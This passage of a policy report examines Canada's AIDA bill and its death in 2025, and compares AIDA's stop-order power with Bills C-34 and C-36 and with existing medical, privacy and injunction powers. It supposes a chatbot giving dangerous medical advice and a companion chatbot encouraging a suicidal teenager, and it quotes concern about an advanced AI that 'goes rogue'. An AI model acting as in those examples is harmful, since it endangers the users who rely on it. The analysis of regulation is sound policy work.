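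Many critics thought the government was wrong to write AIDA without first consulting the public. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) made adequate public consultation their first recommendation. At meeting 109, Perkins asked the four technology companies whether the government had consulted them before introducing the bill. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft said no, and Google's representative said not to her knowledge.

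Champagne told the committee in September 2023 that officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 since its introduction. Perkins complained that most were with academics and think tanks. Because the meetings took place after the bill was introduced, they could improve its details but not settle whether Canada needed this kind of law. Champagne sent the amendments to the committee on 28 November 2023, the day Sookman testified. Sookman later objected that many witnesses had discussed AIDA before the new text was public.

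Some critics wanted to start again. Scassa recommended scrapping AIDA and holding a proper consultation. She told Hemmadi that there was "no prize" for being the first country to regulate AI. Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University also wanted a new law that dealt with monopolies and workers' rights. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025), they later criticised how closely the government had tied AIDA to economic development.

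In 2024 the digital rights group OpenMedia urged the committee to remove AIDA from Bill C-27, which would have let the privacy reforms continue on their own. OpenMedia said the government had failed to consult Indigenous Peoples meaningfully and that neither the bill nor the amendments mentioned their right to control their own data. Other civil society groups preferred to improve AIDA because many MPs seemed willing to keep working on it.

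### The case for passing it

Champagne argued in his November 2023 letter that delay would leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years". He wrote that it would be harder to change people's and businesses' expectations or repair the damage once they depended on the technology. He also thought that uncertainty about the rules would put off investors.

Privacy, human rights and product safety laws already covered some uses of AI, so calling it "unregulated" was too strong. But Sookman himself noted that product safety law might not cover AI in online services. Supporters could therefore argue that waiting would leave a gap, even if AIDA needed more work.

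Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, urged the committee at meeting 108, on 5 February 2024, to pass a law quickly even if it was imperfect. Two days later, several technology companies agreed that AIDA should pass quickly but wanted clearer definitions and more flexibility, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada* (2024).

At meeting 109, Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party said the choice was between trusting a somewhat vague bill and trusting the industry without one, possibly for five years or more. He reminded Meta's representative, Curran, that US regulators had fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for misleading users about privacy. Curran replied that Meta was not arguing against legislation, and had already told another member that self-regulation was not the right approach.

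## Why did the bill die, and what could Canada order today?

Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament at the request of the prime minister, Justin Trudeau. The bill was still before the House industry committee, which had not begun voting on AIDA. The government elected that April chose not to bring AIDA back, and Canada still has no general power to stop a dangerous AI system in an emergency. A bill now before Parliament would let a new regulator give orders to chatbot companies, but only if they break its rules.

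### Twenty months in committee

The House sent C-27 to committee on 24 April 2023, but the committee did not hear its first witnesses until late September. Hearings continued into the winter, and the government sent its rewrite of AIDA two months after they began.

In spring 2024, the committee began clause-by-clause study, in which members debate and vote on each part of a bill. They started with the privacy law in Part 1, which was much longer than AIDA, and progress was slow. One of the main disputes was over the new privacy tribunal in Part 2, which opposition members did not want. The Liberals had a minority of seats, so they needed another party's support to pass the bill. The committee never reached AIDA, which was in Part 3.

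By autumn 2024, the House had almost stopped passing legislation. From late September, the Conservatives prolonged a debate about the government's refusal to hand over unredacted documents on a green technology fund. Committees could still meet, but any bill they sent back to the House would have had to wait.

Prorogation ended the bill, but an early election would probably have ended it anyway. AIDA still needed the rest of the committee's votes, two more stages in the House and Senate approval, and the opposition parties were promising to bring down the government. Objections to AIDA had made it harder to pass, but being part of a large privacy bill also delayed it, because the committee got stuck on privacy before members could vote on any of those objections.

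The House can agree to revive a government bill after prorogation, but it had no chance to revive this one because the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election on 23 March 2025, the day before Parliament was due to return.

### Why the new government left AIDA out

Carney won the election and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits of AI. He also argued that regulation was difficult when the United States and China did not want constraints. He still wanted to protect people's privacy and data.

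The government followed this approach in June 2026. It had a national strategy, AI for All, and introduced two bills, C-34 on online safety and C-36 on privacy. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow et al., 2026) describes the privacy bill as part of putting the strategy into effect. A strategy cannot give a minister legal powers, so any new power to stop an AI system would require legislation. C-36 has no equivalent of AIDA, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

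### Bill C-34 and chatbots

The Parliament of Canada's Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. Most of the bill is about social media, but one division covers chatbots.

The definition of a chatbot service is fairly narrow. The public in Canada must be able to use the service on a website or app, and it must hold human-like conversations using responses that its developer has not fully scripted. It must also be able to simulate a lasting relationship with the user, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy. Many general chatbots would probably qualify because the definition depends on what they can do, regardless of what their makers intend. The new duties would apply only to chatbots that have enough users to pass a threshold set by cabinet or that cabinet designates.

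Companies operating these chatbots would have to:

- take adequate measures to reduce the risk of harmful content, such as content that incites violence or pushes a child towards self-harm;
- make the chatbot interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff;
- reduce the risk that the chatbot will pose as a human or a licensed professional, manipulate users into emotional dependence, or encourage suicide or violence;
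- publish a safety plan that explains, among other things, how they decide whether to alert the police about a user who might kill or seriously injure someone.

The government introduced C-34 on 10 June 2026, and the House debated it in October. By 5 December the heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government now has a majority, so C-34 is much easier to pass than C-27 was.

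Even if the bill passes soon, the Commission will need time to start work. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Conservative MP told the House the government's own estimate was 12 to 18 months or more. In committee testimony published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, also counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. Critics had complained that AIDA, too, left key decisions for later. As with AIDA's 2022 text, the regulator could not use its powers against an AI system until cabinet had written regulations that brought the system under the act.

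### How section 81 compares with section 17

The Commission's main power over chatbots is in section 81 of the proposed Digital Safety Act. If the Commission has reasonable grounds to believe that a company "is contravening or has contravened" the act, it can order the company to take, or refrain from taking, any measure to ensure compliance.

| | Section 17 of AIDA, 2022 text | Section 81 of the Digital Safety Act |
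|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Minister, or the Commissioner if the Minister delegated the power | The Digital Safety Commission |
| What triggers an order | A serious risk of imminent harm | A past or current breach of the act |
| What it covers | High-impact AI systems | Regulated social media, chatbots and other online services |
| Whether it can halt the service | Yes, expressly | Possibly, but the section does not mention halting |
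| What review exists | Judicial review, no appeal | Judicial review, no appeal listed in the bill |

The biggest difference between AIDA and C-34 is what would trigger an order. In the earlier example of a chatbot that tells stroke patients to rest until morning, the danger itself could have justified an order under AIDA. Under C-34, the Commission would first have to find a breach, and bad medical advice is not on the bill's list of harmful content. The bill would cover a chatbot that posed as a doctor, but probably not one that openly described itself as AI. The Commission might argue that the chatbot was encouraging acts that could cause death, but that is a strained reading of advice to rest. Cabinet could add dangerous medical advice to the list by regulation, but this would not help in the first emergency.

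C-34 deals better with a companion chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager to die. Companies would have to guard against this kind of behaviour, and the Commission could order the company to install the missing safeguards. However, a single such conversation would not automatically prove a breach, because the company's duty is to take adequate measures, not to prevent every failure.

The bill is less clear about whether the Commission could make the company switch the chatbot off. If the company had no working safeguards, the Commission could argue that "any measure" is broad enough to include suspending the chatbot until it had them. The company could reply that the government wrote a shutdown power into the 2023 amendments to AIDA but left one out of this bill. A court might accept a temporary suspension more readily than a permanent ban.

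C-34 contains one emergency order, in section 68, but it applies to content on social media. When someone complains about sexual content involving a child, or about an intimate image shared without consent, the Commission must either dismiss the complaint at the outset or order the platform to block the content without delay while the Commission investigates. The complainant must normally have tried to resolve the problem with the platform first. If someone used a chatbot to make a fake nude image and posted it, this order would cover the post but not the chatbot.

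The Commission could act quickly under section 81 too, because the bill allows hearings but does not require one before an order. It could compel witnesses to testify, and its inspectors could demand documents. The bill exempts section 81 orders from the whole Statutory Instruments Act, a wider exemption than AIDA gave stop orders.

Enforcement would be stronger than under AIDA. Like the Minister's stop order, a Commission order could become enforceable as a Federal Court order. But C-34 also makes disobeying the order itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Each further day of disobedience counts as another violation. The maximum fine on criminal conviction is $20 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Fasken's *Government of Canada Introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026).

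The right to challenge an order has improved less. A company accused of a violation could make its case to the Commission, which would decide on the balance of probabilities, but section 81 gives no similar right to a company that receives a compliance order. That company could ask the Commission to reconsider or seek judicial review, but it would still lack the quick factual review available after a product recall.

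Giving the decision to a commission instead of a minister partly answers the complaint about AIDA's conflict of interest, but critics doubt that the Commission will be independent enough. Schuler wrote in *OpenMedia to CHPC* (November 2026) that OpenMedia had asked the heritage committee to strengthen the Commission's independence.

### Bill C-36 and personal data

C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses. The Privacy Commissioner cannot currently order a company to comply with the existing law, as Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains. The bill would give enforcement to a new privacy and consumer data commissioner with the power to issue orders, and the existing Commissioner would lose responsibility for private-sector privacy. Cabinet would appoint the new commissioner, who would work within a renamed and expanded Digital Safety Commission.

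C-36 concerns how businesses handle personal information, so its trigger and coverage differ from AIDA's. An order to stop using people's data could effectively shut down an AI system that depended on that data, but it would do little about a system that was dangerous for another reason, such as the stroke chatbot. The bill also includes rights concerning automated decisions, which could help a rejected job applicant but are not a power to take a hiring tool out of service.

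Bill C-36 would create a conflict of interest similar to the one critics saw in AIDA. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the new Commission would report to Solomon, who is also trying to attract AI investment.

C-36 is moving more slowly than C-34. Solomon introduced it on 15 June 2026, and it was waiting for second-reading debate when Parliament left for the summer. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that the fall session would decide the bill's fate. On 10 November, Solomon was still describing what his privacy legislation would do. The bill may also take years to have any effect. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives an expected start date of about 2030.

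### What existing law can stop

Canada can already stop some dangerous AI systems, depending on what they do. Solomon gave medical devices as an example in November 2026: "You can't develop an AI medical device and just release it" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*). This is mostly right, although the lowest-risk devices do not need their own licence.

Health Canada can also act after a device goes on sale. Under the Medical Devices Regulations, the Minister of Health can suspend a licence without first hearing from the company if this is necessary to prevent injury. The Minister must give written reasons, and the company can then ask for a hearing. Under the Food and Drugs Act, the Minister can order a recall if a device presents "a serious or imminent risk of injury to health". Because the risk can be either serious or imminent, this power is easier to use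 than section 17 of the bill, which required a serious risk of imminent harm.

These powers would work well against software sold to detect strokes but probably not against a general chatbot, because they depend on whether the company sells or represents the product for a medical purpose.

Other regulators have powers in their own fields. The transport minister can order a carmaker to correct a safety defect, which could include faulty self-driving software, and the federal banking regulator can direct a bank to stop an unsafe practice. The recall power for consumer products may help when AI is part of a physical product, such as a toy, but it is poorly suited to online services.

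Provincial regulators have already used privacy law to order an AI company to stop offering a service. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos from the internet and sold facial recognition software that police used to identify people. In December 2021, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop offering this service in the province, and Alberta and Quebec issued similar orders. This kind of process can end an unlawful practice, but it is far too slow for an emergency. The commissioners had started investigating almost two years earlier, and Clearview had left the Canadian market before the orders came. A court upheld British Columbia's order in December 2024.

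People facing harm can also ask a court for an injunction, and a judge can grant a temporary one quickly. But they have to bring a case, show legal grounds for it and persuade the judge that they cannot wait for a trial. A regulator with a stop power could act as soon as it had enough evidence.

### The most advanced systems

The gaps matter most for general-purpose systems because no single regulator is responsible for them. Solomon said in November 2026 that the risk of an advanced system that "goes rogue" was "a real concern". He said the government had put another $50 million into the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests AI models, and was working with the United Kingdom on the risk. According to Jäger, he also argued that solving the problem would require building better AI. The institute might find that a model is dangerous, but as a research body it cannot order a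 company to withdraw it.

Solomon and Carney have also proposed an international Technology Stability Board, where countries would cooperate on testing models, reporting incidents and deciding how to release new systems. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Solomon discussed an international safety body with his G7 counterparts in September and said on 3 December that Canada wanted one set up very quickly.

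This proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot make legally binding decisions. A similar board for AI could warn Canada about a dangerous model and help countries respond together. Canada would still need a power in its own law to make a company stop offering the model.
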